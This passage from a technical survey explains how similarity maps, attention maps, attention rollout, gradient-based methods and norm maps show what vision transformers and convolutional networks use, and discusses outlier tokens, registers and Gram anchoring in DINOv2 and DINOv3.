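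Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended the idea from grid locations to pixels. Their method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output value back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. BiLRP does this for every coordinate $m$ of both embeddings, then multiplies and adds the results:

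$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}.$$

Here $i$ is a pixel in one image and $i'$ a pixel in the other. In a network of ReLU layers without bias terms, the pair values add up to the dot product.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer by training a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. BiLRP's pairs agreed with the true matches better than those of three simpler methods. The result depended on a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and photographs have no known answer to use in choosing that setting.

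For photographs, they used VGG-16 and took the dot product of its last feature grids without pooling. The network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. They also compared frames of sports videos to see whether frames stayed similar when things moved. Nearby frames were 4.0 times as similar as frames in general at the last layer, compared with 2.3 times at an early layer. This may partly reflect growing tolerance of movement, but BiLRP attributed some of the similarity to a corner flag behind a footballer and to a small red object in the grass near a golfer. The unpooled dot product compares values at the same grid positions, so it is not surprising that objects that stay still contribute a lot.

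In the maps of faces, the last layer's similarity came from a few features, such as the eyes or nose, while an intermediate layer's came from a wider area. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, and this could be tested. Linear classifiers trained on the last layer identified 19% of faces correctly in one collection and 75% in another, while those trained on the intermediate layer identified 62% and 92%. These results support the suspicion but don't confirm which regions the network matched.

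Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, instead proposes drawing lines between the 20 pairs of feature vectors with the highest cosine similarity. This takes less computation because it needs only a normal run of the network, but it ranks pairs by resemblance rather than contribution. In the toy example, the cosine is 0.71 for *d* and *q* and 0.32 for *c* and *q*, yet the second pair contributes twice as much to the dot product. Karjauv offers the method as a demonstration and doesn't measure its accuracy.

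*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for recognising individual animals. Its method, PAIR-X, finds pairs of feature vectors in an intermediate layer that are each other's closest match across the two images. It scores each pair by multiplying together the two locations' relevance to the embeddings' cosine similarity, then traces the top matches back to pixels. A high score doesn't prove that the two locations matter because of each other, since each may be relevant because of a different part of the other image.

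The tests of PAIR-X covered 34 collections of animal pictures and one of buildings. In 29 of the 35 collections, the matches fitted a single geometric alignment of the two pictures better for correct identifications than for wrong ones that the model had scored equally highly. The separation was large for giraffes (0.57), whose coats are densely patterned, and absent for dog faces (−0.01). A poor fit could therefore help an expert spot a wrong identification. But this measure of fit uses all the matches before the relevance scores filter them, so it doesn't test whether the displayed matches are the ones that made the embeddings similar.

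### Comparing an image with a concept

A vision transformer's class token isn't an average of its patch tokens, so its similarity to another embedding has no exact split of this kind. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use gradients to approximate one. They average the embeddings of some example images to get a concept embedding $\ell_c$, then take the dot product $g=\ell\cdot\ell_c$ with the embedding $\ell$ of a new image. The value for patch token $t_i$ is

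$$S_i=\sum_k t_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial t_{i,k}} .$$

The tokens here are the inputs to the transformer's last block. The result would be exact if $g$ were linear in them. It covers only the last block, and patches have already exchanged information in the earlier ones.

Because $\ell_c$ is an average, the concept map is the average of the maps for the individual example images. It is therefore a counterpart, for transformers, to Stylianou and colleagues' class maps, and it doesn't require a trained classifier.

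When 30 pictures of hammers defined the concept, the map of a set of tools highlighted the hammer, but also the wooden handles of some screwdrivers. With 30 pictures of zebras, the map highlighted part of an elephant's trunk, and Brocki and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the wrinkles as if they were stripes. They blurred pixels and measured the effect on the output only for maps of class scores, so the evidence for the concept maps is again visual. The zebra pictures also share more than stripes, so the average of their embeddings may encode grassland or simply a large animal, and the trunk could match either.

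In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) ask which property makes two images' embeddings similar. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concept directions, shift both embeddings along each direction, and record how much the similarity changes. If the elephant resembles zebras because of its wrinkles, shifting its embedding away from a "stripes" direction should reduce the similarity more than shifting it away from a "grassland" direction.

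## Attention weights of the class token

Each attention layer in a vision transformer computes a weight for every patch when it updates the class token. Laying these weights over the image gives an attention map, which takes one run of the network and needs no labels, gradients or second image. The exact splits that work for pooled embeddings don't apply to the class token.

### One attention layer

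An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the class token, the layer takes the dot product of the class token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token, divides by the square root of the number of entries $d$, and passes the results through a softmax. The output $o$ is the average of the values $v_i$ under these weights:

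$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},\qquad o=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Suppose an image has three patches whose scaled dot products are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. (For simplicity, this leaves out the class token's weight on itself.)

To draw the map for a 14×14 grid of patches, a researcher discards the class token's weight on itself and puts the other 196 weights in the patches' positions. Softmax weights are always positive, so the map can't show evidence against anything. They also add up to one, so a patch can gain weight only if other tokens lose some.

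Each head in a layer has its own matrices and its own map. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, describes the usual method, which averages the last layer's maps over the heads and applies a threshold to get an outline of the object. If one head puts all its weight on a dog and another puts all its weight on a ball, the average is the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly between the two.

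Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, measured how much averaging attention maps over heads can hide. They trained a transformer with the DINOv2 recipe, and again with two extra losses that push heads to specialise in different regions. They computed the entropy of the attention weights, scaled so that 1 means equal weight everywhere. The extra losses lowered the average entropy of single heads from 0.88 to 0.75, but the entropy of the averaged map fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

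### DINO and the popularity of attention maps

Attention maps became popular in vision largely through DINO, a method for training without labels that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO is a form of distillation in which the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of a picture, while the student also receives several small ones. The student therefore has to match the teacher's output for most of the picture when given only a small piece of it.

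Caron and colleagues plotted the class token's attention weights in the last layer, using a different colour for each head. They used larger images and 8×8 patches, which gave 3,600 patches per image and much finer maps than a 14×14 grid allows. In their examples, different heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

To measure the match, they kept the most heavily weighted patches, up to 60% of the total weight, and compared this mask with the objects' true outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. The score is the area shared by the mask and the objects, divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives this score in percent for a small transformer with 16×16-pixel patches. MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL are other ways to train without labels.

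| Training | Overlap with true outlines |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Supervised | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

(The paper's appendix gives the threshold as 80% for the same scores, so one of the two figures is presumably a slip.)

The supervised transformer scored only five points above one with random weights, while DINO, trained without outlines or labels, scored 24 points above it. Segmentation methods soon built on such attention maps. The survey describes one, MaskDistill, that uses the class token's weights to choose the patches from which it grows a mask.

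The table also shows that the effect isn't specific to DINO, since all four label-free methods scored between 45 and 48. Better masks did not go with better recognition. BYOL had the best masks, but Caron and colleagues report 71.4% ImageNet accuracy for a linear classifier on its features, against 77.0% for DINO. The supervised transformer had the worst masks of the trained networks but the highest accuracy, at 79.8%.

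### Poor maps from good networks

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) examined the class token's attention maps at every layer of six transformers of the same size. At each layer, it scored the head whose map best matched the objects' true outlines. In all six networks the overlap stopped improving around layers 3 to 6, so the networks could separate objects from background well before the last layer.

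The overlap then dropped sharply in two of the networks, a supervised classifier and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Their later maps showed a few scattered bright patches, in patterns that repeated across heads and layers and had no apparent connection with the picture. But the features continued to improve in these same layers, so a map that looks meaningless doesn't imply that the features are poor. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scene has already been parsed by this point and that the later layers compute the final decision.

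Nozawa and colleagues compared more recent public models. They averaged attention across the last layer's heads and kept the patches above the map's mean. DeiT III is a transformer trained on labeled images. Registers are extra tokens that reduce stray bright patches in the maps. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Overlap, ImageNet | Pixels correct, ImageNet | Overlap, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
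| DeiT III | 38.2 | 59.7 | 38.0 |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 72.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 74.0 | 55.5 |

The models trained without labels still have the best maps, but the four models also differ in their training images, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Registers slightly improved the overlap but lowered the share of correct pixels on ImageNet.

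The same paper has better-controlled evidence that a model with better attention maps can have worse features. Nozawa and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer with the same DINOv2 recipe. The smaller one's attention maps overlapped better with ImageNet objects (68.3% against 63.7%), but a linear classifier trained to label each location did better with the larger one's features. The researchers' extra losses raised the larger model's overlap to 67.3% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier from 82.6% to 81.8%.

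### A weight is not a contribution

An attention map shows the weights $a_i$, but the layer's output is a sum of the products $a_i v_i$. A patch with a large weight adds little if its value vector $v_i$ is short. In the table, the three patches from the earlier example have value vectors with lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
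| Patch 1 | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Patch 3 | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | | (−0.03, 0.4) | |

Patch 1 is by far the brightest on the map but contributes the least to the output. The direction of a contribution matters as well as its length. If a class score depends only on the first entry of the output, patch 2 adds nothing to the score, while patch 3, the darkest on the map, has the largest effect and lowers it.

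Patch 1 adds almost nothing to the output itself, but its weight still matters because it reduces the weight on the other patches. If the layer could not use patch 1, the softmax would redistribute its weight, raising patch 2's weight to 2/3 and patch 3's to 1/3. The output would change from (−0.03, 0.4) to about (−0.33, 1.33). Neither patch 1's weight of 0.7 nor its contribution of 0.07 predicts this change.

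The map also omits most of the network. Each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector through the residual connection. If the class token was (5, 1) before the layer, it is (4.97, 1.4) afterwards. A map of the last layer shows only how the network weighted the patches for this final adjustment, not how earlier layers produced (5, 1). It also leaves out the small feed-forward network that changes each token again after the attention step, and a map from an earlier layer leaves out all later layers as well.

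Patch tokens exchange information in every layer, so a bright spot on the sky in the last layer's attention map may reflect information about a bird next to it.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to account for this mixing. Their method, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all the layers to the input. Let $W^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token that the layer updates. Rollout mixes each table equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

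$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad M=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)} .$$

The class token's row of $M$ is the map. For example, a network might have two layers and two patches, *p* and *q*. In layer 1, *p* attends only to *q*, while *q* and the class token each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the class token attends only to *p*, so that layer's attention map shows 1 for *p* and 0 for *q*. In rollout, half of the class token comes from *p*, and half of *p* comes from *q*, so each patch gets 0.25 and the class token keeps 0.5. Rollout gives the better description because information from *q* did reach the class token through *p*.

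Attention rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token from attention weights alone, which requires strong assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important and gives the residual connection exactly half the weight in every layer. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so a patch with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector still looks important. All its values are positive, so contributions that cancel in the network add up in the map.

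Abnar and Zuidema tested it on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and checked whether ranking the words by attention score gave the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

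| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

At the last layer, from which people usually draw attention maps, rollout did much better than the weights themselves. Its advantage was smaller when the rankings were compared with gradients instead (0.54 against 0.46). On a second model, which classified texts as positive or negative, both correlations with gradients were close to zero (0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the weights). A variant called attention flow limits each path to its smallest weight instead of multiplying the weights along it. Its last-layer scores were similar or slightly better, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is a serious drawback for images.

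### Adding the class and the rest of the network

Like the attention weights and the channel average, rollout gives the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, called it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention weights, and replaced the weights in the rollout product with numbers that depend on the class:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\Big(\max\big(0,\;G^{(l)}_h\odot S^{(l)}_h\big)\Big).$$

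Here $h$ runs over the heads and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. $G$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. In the three-patch example, for a score that depends only on the first entry, the gradients are 0.1, 0 and −1, so they carry information about the value vectors that the weights lack. $S$ is each weight's relevance, computed with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that covers all the layers, including the feed-forward networks. Like Grad-CAM, the formula sets negative values to zero, which hides evidence against the class.

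Chefer and colleagues tested the method by measuring how well its maps overlap with object outlines, and by removing parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on both tests.

A recent alternative, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), uses the fact that an attention layer is a linear operation on an image's tokens once the attention weights for that image are fixed. The other layers can be written in a similar way. Multiplying these operations together gives one matrix that maps the pixels to the class score and includes the value vectors, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. This matrix tends to contain a grid pattern from the patches, so *DAVE* averages it over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image.

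The table compares DAVE with the method of Chefer and colleagues on four transformers. "Peak" is the percentage of images in which the map's highest point lies on the object, and "share" is the percentage of the map's total that lies inside the object's bounding box.

| Network | Chefer, peak | DAVE, peak | Chefer, share | DAVE, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.0 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B | 55.5 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
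| DeiT III-B | 52.3 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO-B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 83.4 |

DAVE won seven of the eight comparisons, some of them narrowly. Its inventors, Wróbel and colleagues, ran these tests, which measure plausibility, but they also report that the class probability was best preserved when they deleted the pixels DAVE ranked lowest. They didn't include plain attention maps or rollout, so the results can't show how much either method improves on those.

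DAVE holds the attention weights fixed, deliberately leaving out how a change in the pixels would change them, because that part of the gradient is unstable. In the three-patch example, such a method would credit patch 1 with its contribution of 0.07 but miss its larger effect, which is to reduce the weights of the other two patches.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers on language models had already argued about how far attention weights explain a prediction. Abnar and Zuidema cite "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) for the view that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) for the view that attention can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. These views are compatible, since a map can be plausible without being faithful.

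A single head's output doesn't determine its attention map, which supports the sceptics up to a point. In DINO's small transformer, the class token has 197 weights per head, and each value vector has 64 entries. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes 64 conditions on the weights, and making them add up to one imposes another. That leaves at least 132 independent ways to adjust the weights without changing the output. For example, if two patches of clear sky have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other changes only the map.

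However, the network computed one particular set of weights for this image from its own queries and keys, and it might never produce the alternative weights. The map accurately records that step but doesn't show how much the step mattered.

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, removed attention altogether. They replaced the attention layers of a DINOv2 model one by one with small networks that process each token separately, so that patches could no longer exchange information. They trained the replacements to imitate the original activations, then trained the whole network on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 72.6% or 73.0%, depending on how they measured similarity to the original activations, compared with 81.0% for the original model. Without the imitation stage, it was 68.7%.

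Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that communication between tokens isn't necessary for image classification. That is fair if they mean that a network can classify reasonably well without it, but the error rate rose from 19% to about 27%, so the communication was clearly useful. The converted network also has newly trained weights, so its success doesn't show that the original made little use of attention. But because it can correctly label nearly three quarters of ImageNet pictures without computing any attention weights, a convincing attention map on one of those pictures isn't evidence that recognising the object required attention.

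## Channel averages, norms and outlier patches in vision transformers

Attention maps leave out the patch tokens' own values. To visualise those values, people use two methods from convolutional networks. They average each token's channels, or plot the length of each token's vector as a norm map. Both methods run on a transformer, but signed activations and layer normalisation change what the maps show.

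### Signs and normalisation

A patch token's channels can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when averaged, unlike the channels in the last grid of a standard ResNet, which contains no negative numbers. For example, the token (3, 1, −1, −3) has a channel average of 0, the same as a token made entirely of zeros.

Layer normalisation removes more. Vision transformers generally apply it to every token before each attention layer and each feed-forward network, and once more at the end. For a token $t$ whose $d$ channels have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output is

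$$y_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{t_k-\mu}{\sigma}+b_k ,$$

where the learned scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $b_k$ are the same for every token. Before the scale and shift, the channels of every token average zero and their squares average one, so every token has the norm $\sqrt d$. With four channels, that is 2.

| Token | Channel mean | Mean absolute value | Norm | After normalisation | Mean absolute value after |
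|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1, −3) | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | 0.89 |
| (30, 10, −10, −30) | 0 | 20 | 44.7 | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | 0.89 |
| (13, 11, 9, 7) | 10 | 10 | 20.5 | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | 0.89 |
| (30, −10, −10, −10) | 0 | 15 | 34.6 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 0.87 |

The first three tokens start with very different norms but become identical. At this point, a norm map and a channel-mean map each have the same value everywhere. Rescaling either map to its own minimum and maximum would produce a heatmap of rounding errors.

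The learned scale and shift come next, so maps of the finished output aren't flat. Apart from a constant, the channel mean is now

$$\frac1d\sum_k \gamma_k\,\frac{t_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is a probe map with the learned scales as weights. With the scales (2, 1, 1, 1), the token (3, 1, −1, −3) averages 0.34 and its opposite, (−3, −1, 1, 3), averages −0.34, although they are equally long. Training chose these scales to suit whatever comes after the normalisation, and their sum has no particular meaning.

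The mean absolute value after normalisation measures how evenly a token's activation is spread over its channels. In the table, the last token is 7.5 times as bright as the first before normalisation and slightly darker afterwards. The reversal can be large with 768 channels, where a token with a single dominant channel would get about 0.07, compared with about 0.8 for a token whose values follow a bell curve. A patch can therefore be the brightest on a map taken before the last normalisation and the darkest on one taken after it.

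Which map is more useful depends on how the model builds its embedding. If the model averages the patch tokens after normalisation, the first two tokens in the table contribute equally, and a norm map taken before normalisation exaggerates the second token's contribution tenfold. If it averages them before normalisation, the second token does contribute ten times as much. If the embedding is the class token, neither map shows a contribution, because the final patch tokens don't feed into it.

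### Outlier tokens in DINOv2

LOST, which finds objects without labels by comparing patches, worked well on the original DINO but poorly on its stronger successor, DINOv2. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a likely reason in the norm maps. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but a separate group, absent from the original DINO, had far higher norms. They classed tokens with norms above 150 as outliers, which made up 2.37% of all tokens.

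The outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to fall on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, and more often near the border than in the middle. In the official model, the positions where outliers were most common also formed vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code resized the position vectors. Correcting the resizing removed the stripes but not the outliers.

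They trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contained. One probe predicted the token's position in the grid, another reconstructed the pixels of its patch, and others classified the whole image.

| | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
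| ImageNet accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

An outlier token contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does, and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

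The gap between outlier and ordinary patches is very large for identifying car models but small for ImageNet, where ordinary patches do surprisingly well. A single ordinary token, chosen at random and originally covering just 14×14 pixels, was enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 for two thirds of the images. Most patches that small don't show enough to identify the class, so ordinary tokens must also carry a lot of information from elsewhere in the image.

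### Adding registers

If the model overwrites patch tokens because it needs working space, giving it extra tokens should stop the overwriting. Darcet and colleagues added a few register tokens with learned starting values to the input. The model processes these registers in every layer and discards them at the end. The researchers trained DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) with and without four registers. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three. In DINOv2, even one register removed the visible artefacts from the attention maps.

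The high norms moved to the registers. A probe on a single register classified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from an outlier patch in a matching model without registers. Ordinary patches hardly changed. Probes on them classified aircraft with 15.5% accuracy without a register and 14.5% with one. In a similar comparison, the patches kept about the same information about position and pixels.

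The table shows the effect on three tasks. The segmentation column gives the overlap score of a linear classifier that labels every location in ADE20k, a collection of annotated scenes. The last column gives the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 11.7 |
| DeiT III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
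| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 |

Registers greatly improved LOST's results on two of the models and slightly worsened them on OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the attention layer's value vectors, which already looked smooth without registers. The matrix that computes the values seems to remove the outliers. The original DINO, which never had outliers, still scored highest, at 61.9%.

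### What did and didn't replicate

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments on public models and added others. Like Darcet and colleagues, they measured norms just before the last layer normalisation, but counted the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on single tokens. The last column uses the class token, or the average of the tokens for Swin and PVT, which have no class token.

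| | Position, ordinary | Position, outlier | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, outlier | ImageNet, whole embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48 | 7.60 | 50.04 | 68.33 | 81.56 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 | 19.18 | 55.61 | 57.00 | 74.81 |
| DeiT III-M | 7.53 | 7.05 | 69.18 | 78.96 | 81.08 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 | 8.19 | 59.22 | 69.48 | 75.77 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 | 13.38 | 74.12 | 76.16 | 82.01 |
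| PVT-b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 69.29 | 63.54 | 80.89 |

The original finding held up well in DINOv2-G, the giant model that Darcet and colleagues had studied. Probes on its outlier tokens predicted the patch's position poorly, but they predicted the class of the picture much better than probes on ordinary patches did. If a patch of sky is the brightest spot on this model's norm map, its token may well hold information about the aeroplane next to it. The outliers still held some information about position, since the probe's guesses were off by 7.41 patches on average, compared with 14.15 for always guessing the centre.

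DINOv2-S works as a control because its norm map shows no artefacts. A 2% cutoff still produces "outliers", as it would in any model, but in DINOv2-S they had an advantage of only 1.4 points in classification.

Small models can have outliers too. OpenCLIP-B had higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP-H, and DeiT III-S had scattered high values, while DINOv2-B had no notable ones. Darcet and colleagues had also noticed outliers in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT III models, so the size threshold they reported was a finding about DINOv2 only. Neither team could identify which part of the training causes outliers.

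The loss of local information is less clear outside DINOv2-G. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that position is also hard to predict from outliers in the smaller models, but accuracy was half a point lower for outliers than for ordinary patches in DeiT III-M, and slightly higher in OpenCLIP-B. The pixel test is better evidence of the loss, since the reconstruction error in both models was at least 1.7 times as high for outliers as for ordinary patches.

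Swin and PVT are transformers with some of the structure of a convolutional network. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and PVT shrinks its grid of tokens in stages. Swin-S's high-norm tokens clustered on coherent image regions and were slightly more useful than ordinary tokens for reconstructing their own pixels. PVT-b2's high-norm tokens were less useful than ordinary tokens for classification, but they predicted their own positions perfectly.

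Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that PVT uses high-norm tokens to preserve coarse spatial structure, but there may be a simpler explanation. PVT's last grid has only 7×7 cells, so the top 2% is about one cell per image. The norm maps show PVT's high values concentrated in particular regions. If they nearly always fall in the same cell, a probe can predict a high-norm token's position just by identifying it as high-norm.

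### The neurons behind the outliers

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the step that creates the outliers. They ran 1,000 ImageNet pictures through OpenCLIP-B and recorded the highest patch norm after every attention layer and every feed-forward network. The norm jumped at the feed-forward network of layer 6, and immediately afterwards the class token's attention began to concentrate on single patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that network were consistently very active at the outliers. DINOv2-L showed the same pattern at layer 17, with fewer than 25 neurons.

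Jiang and colleagues then edited these "register neurons" by copying each neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to that patch, and so did the class token's attention. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit to random neurons had no such effect, even with equally high activations.

Jiang and colleagues also used this to add a register without retraining. They gave a trained model one extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations into it. The table compares this model with a DINOv2-L trained with registers. The last two columns show how well the last layer's attention map, averaged over heads, matches the true outlines of objects in ImageNet pictures. All numbers are percentages.

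| | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Objects located | Overlap with outlines | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 38.9 | 87.6 |

The added register provided most of the benefit for object discovery. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the outliers by setting the register neurons to zero everywhere in OpenCLIP-B, its accuracy at matching ImageNet pictures to class names fell by about 20%. But moving the outliers into the added register left that accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. The network evidently depends on the outliers but not on where they are in the picture, so their position on a norm map is weak evidence of which part of the picture matters.

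The same experiments help explain a puzzling result from the replication. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominated the attention map but had ordinary norms, and they rightly warn that the two kinds of map aren't interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest patch norms in this model drop in the last layer. That layer's attention weights depend on the tokens that enter it, while the norm map shows the tokens that leave it. A patch could therefore be an outlier when the class token attends to it but have an ordinary norm in the layer's output.

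Layer normalisation may explain how an outlier loses its local content. In OpenCLIP, the register neurons write especially large values into a few channels. Suppose two tokens have opposite content, (3, 1, −1, −3) and (−3, −1, 1, 3), and 100 is added to the first channel of each. After normalisation they become (1.73, −0.53, −0.58, −0.62) and (1.73, −0.63, −0.58, −0.53), which are almost the same. Later layers still receive the difference between the tokens, but it is much smaller.

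Jiang and colleagues used this to counter a known weakness of CLIP, which may name an object after a word written on it. In about 1,000 pictures with misleading words, such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut this to 7.5%, and painting over the writing with its average colour cut it to 7.6%, so an outlier masks a patch's content about as well as paint does.

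### Outlier channels in DINOv3

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2 model. Early versions without registers had high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas, and adding four registers removed them. But registers didn't affect a second kind of outlier, in which a few channels had extremely large values in every patch of every image. These values grew with depth and during training.

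Such channels can dominate a channel average. Suppose a token has 1,000 channels, one of which is around 2,000 and varies by about 100 from patch to patch, while the other 999 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The large channel moves the average by about 0.1 between patches, and all the others together move it by about 0.03, so the map mostly shows the large channel.

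Maps of norm and cosine similarity are also affected. The norm of this token is about 2,000 regardless of the values in the other channels, and the cosine similarity between any two patches is above 0.999.

These large activations are also a counterexample to the assumption behind activation maps that larger activations are more important. When Siméoni and colleagues removed the outlier channels from the trained model, its performance hardly changed. The channels do seem to matter during training, because penalising them then made the model worse.

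The last layer normalisation learns small scales for these channels, and Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it before using the final features. They advise against simply reusing it on earlier layers, where its learned scales may not fit. For those layers, standardising each channel over many images works better because it removes values that are high in every image.

### Patches that drift towards the class token

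A norm map can also look smooth when the patch tokens have lost local detail. As the large DINOv3 model trained, a linear classifier on its class token kept improving, but segmentation from its patch tokens began to worsen after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Registers kept the patch norms stable throughout, so a norm map would not have shown this decline.

Siméoni and colleagues found the problem by comparing the directions of token vectors. The cosine similarity between the patch tokens and the class token rose during training, which means that the patches became less specific to their locations. They also mapped the similarity between one chosen patch and all the others. At 200,000 steps, the bright area was smooth and stayed close to related parts of the image. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches were bright too.

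Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an early version of the model as a reference. Let $X$ contain the current model's patch features for one image, one row per patch, with each row scaled to length 1, and let $X'$ contain the early version's. Then $XX^\top$ is the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|XX^{\top}-X'X'^{\top}\right\|_F^2 ,$$

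the sum of squared differences between the two tables. If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the early version and now have 0.8, their entry adds 0.36. The features themselves are free to change as long as the similarities between them don't, so the model can keep learning.

Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and it repaired even badly degraded features. The segmentation score on ADE20k rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when they computed the reference similarities from larger images and smoothed them. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. The loss directly rewards similarity maps like the early ones, so cleaner maps were expected. The higher segmentation score is better evidence that the patches had recovered local information.

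### Reading a cleaner map

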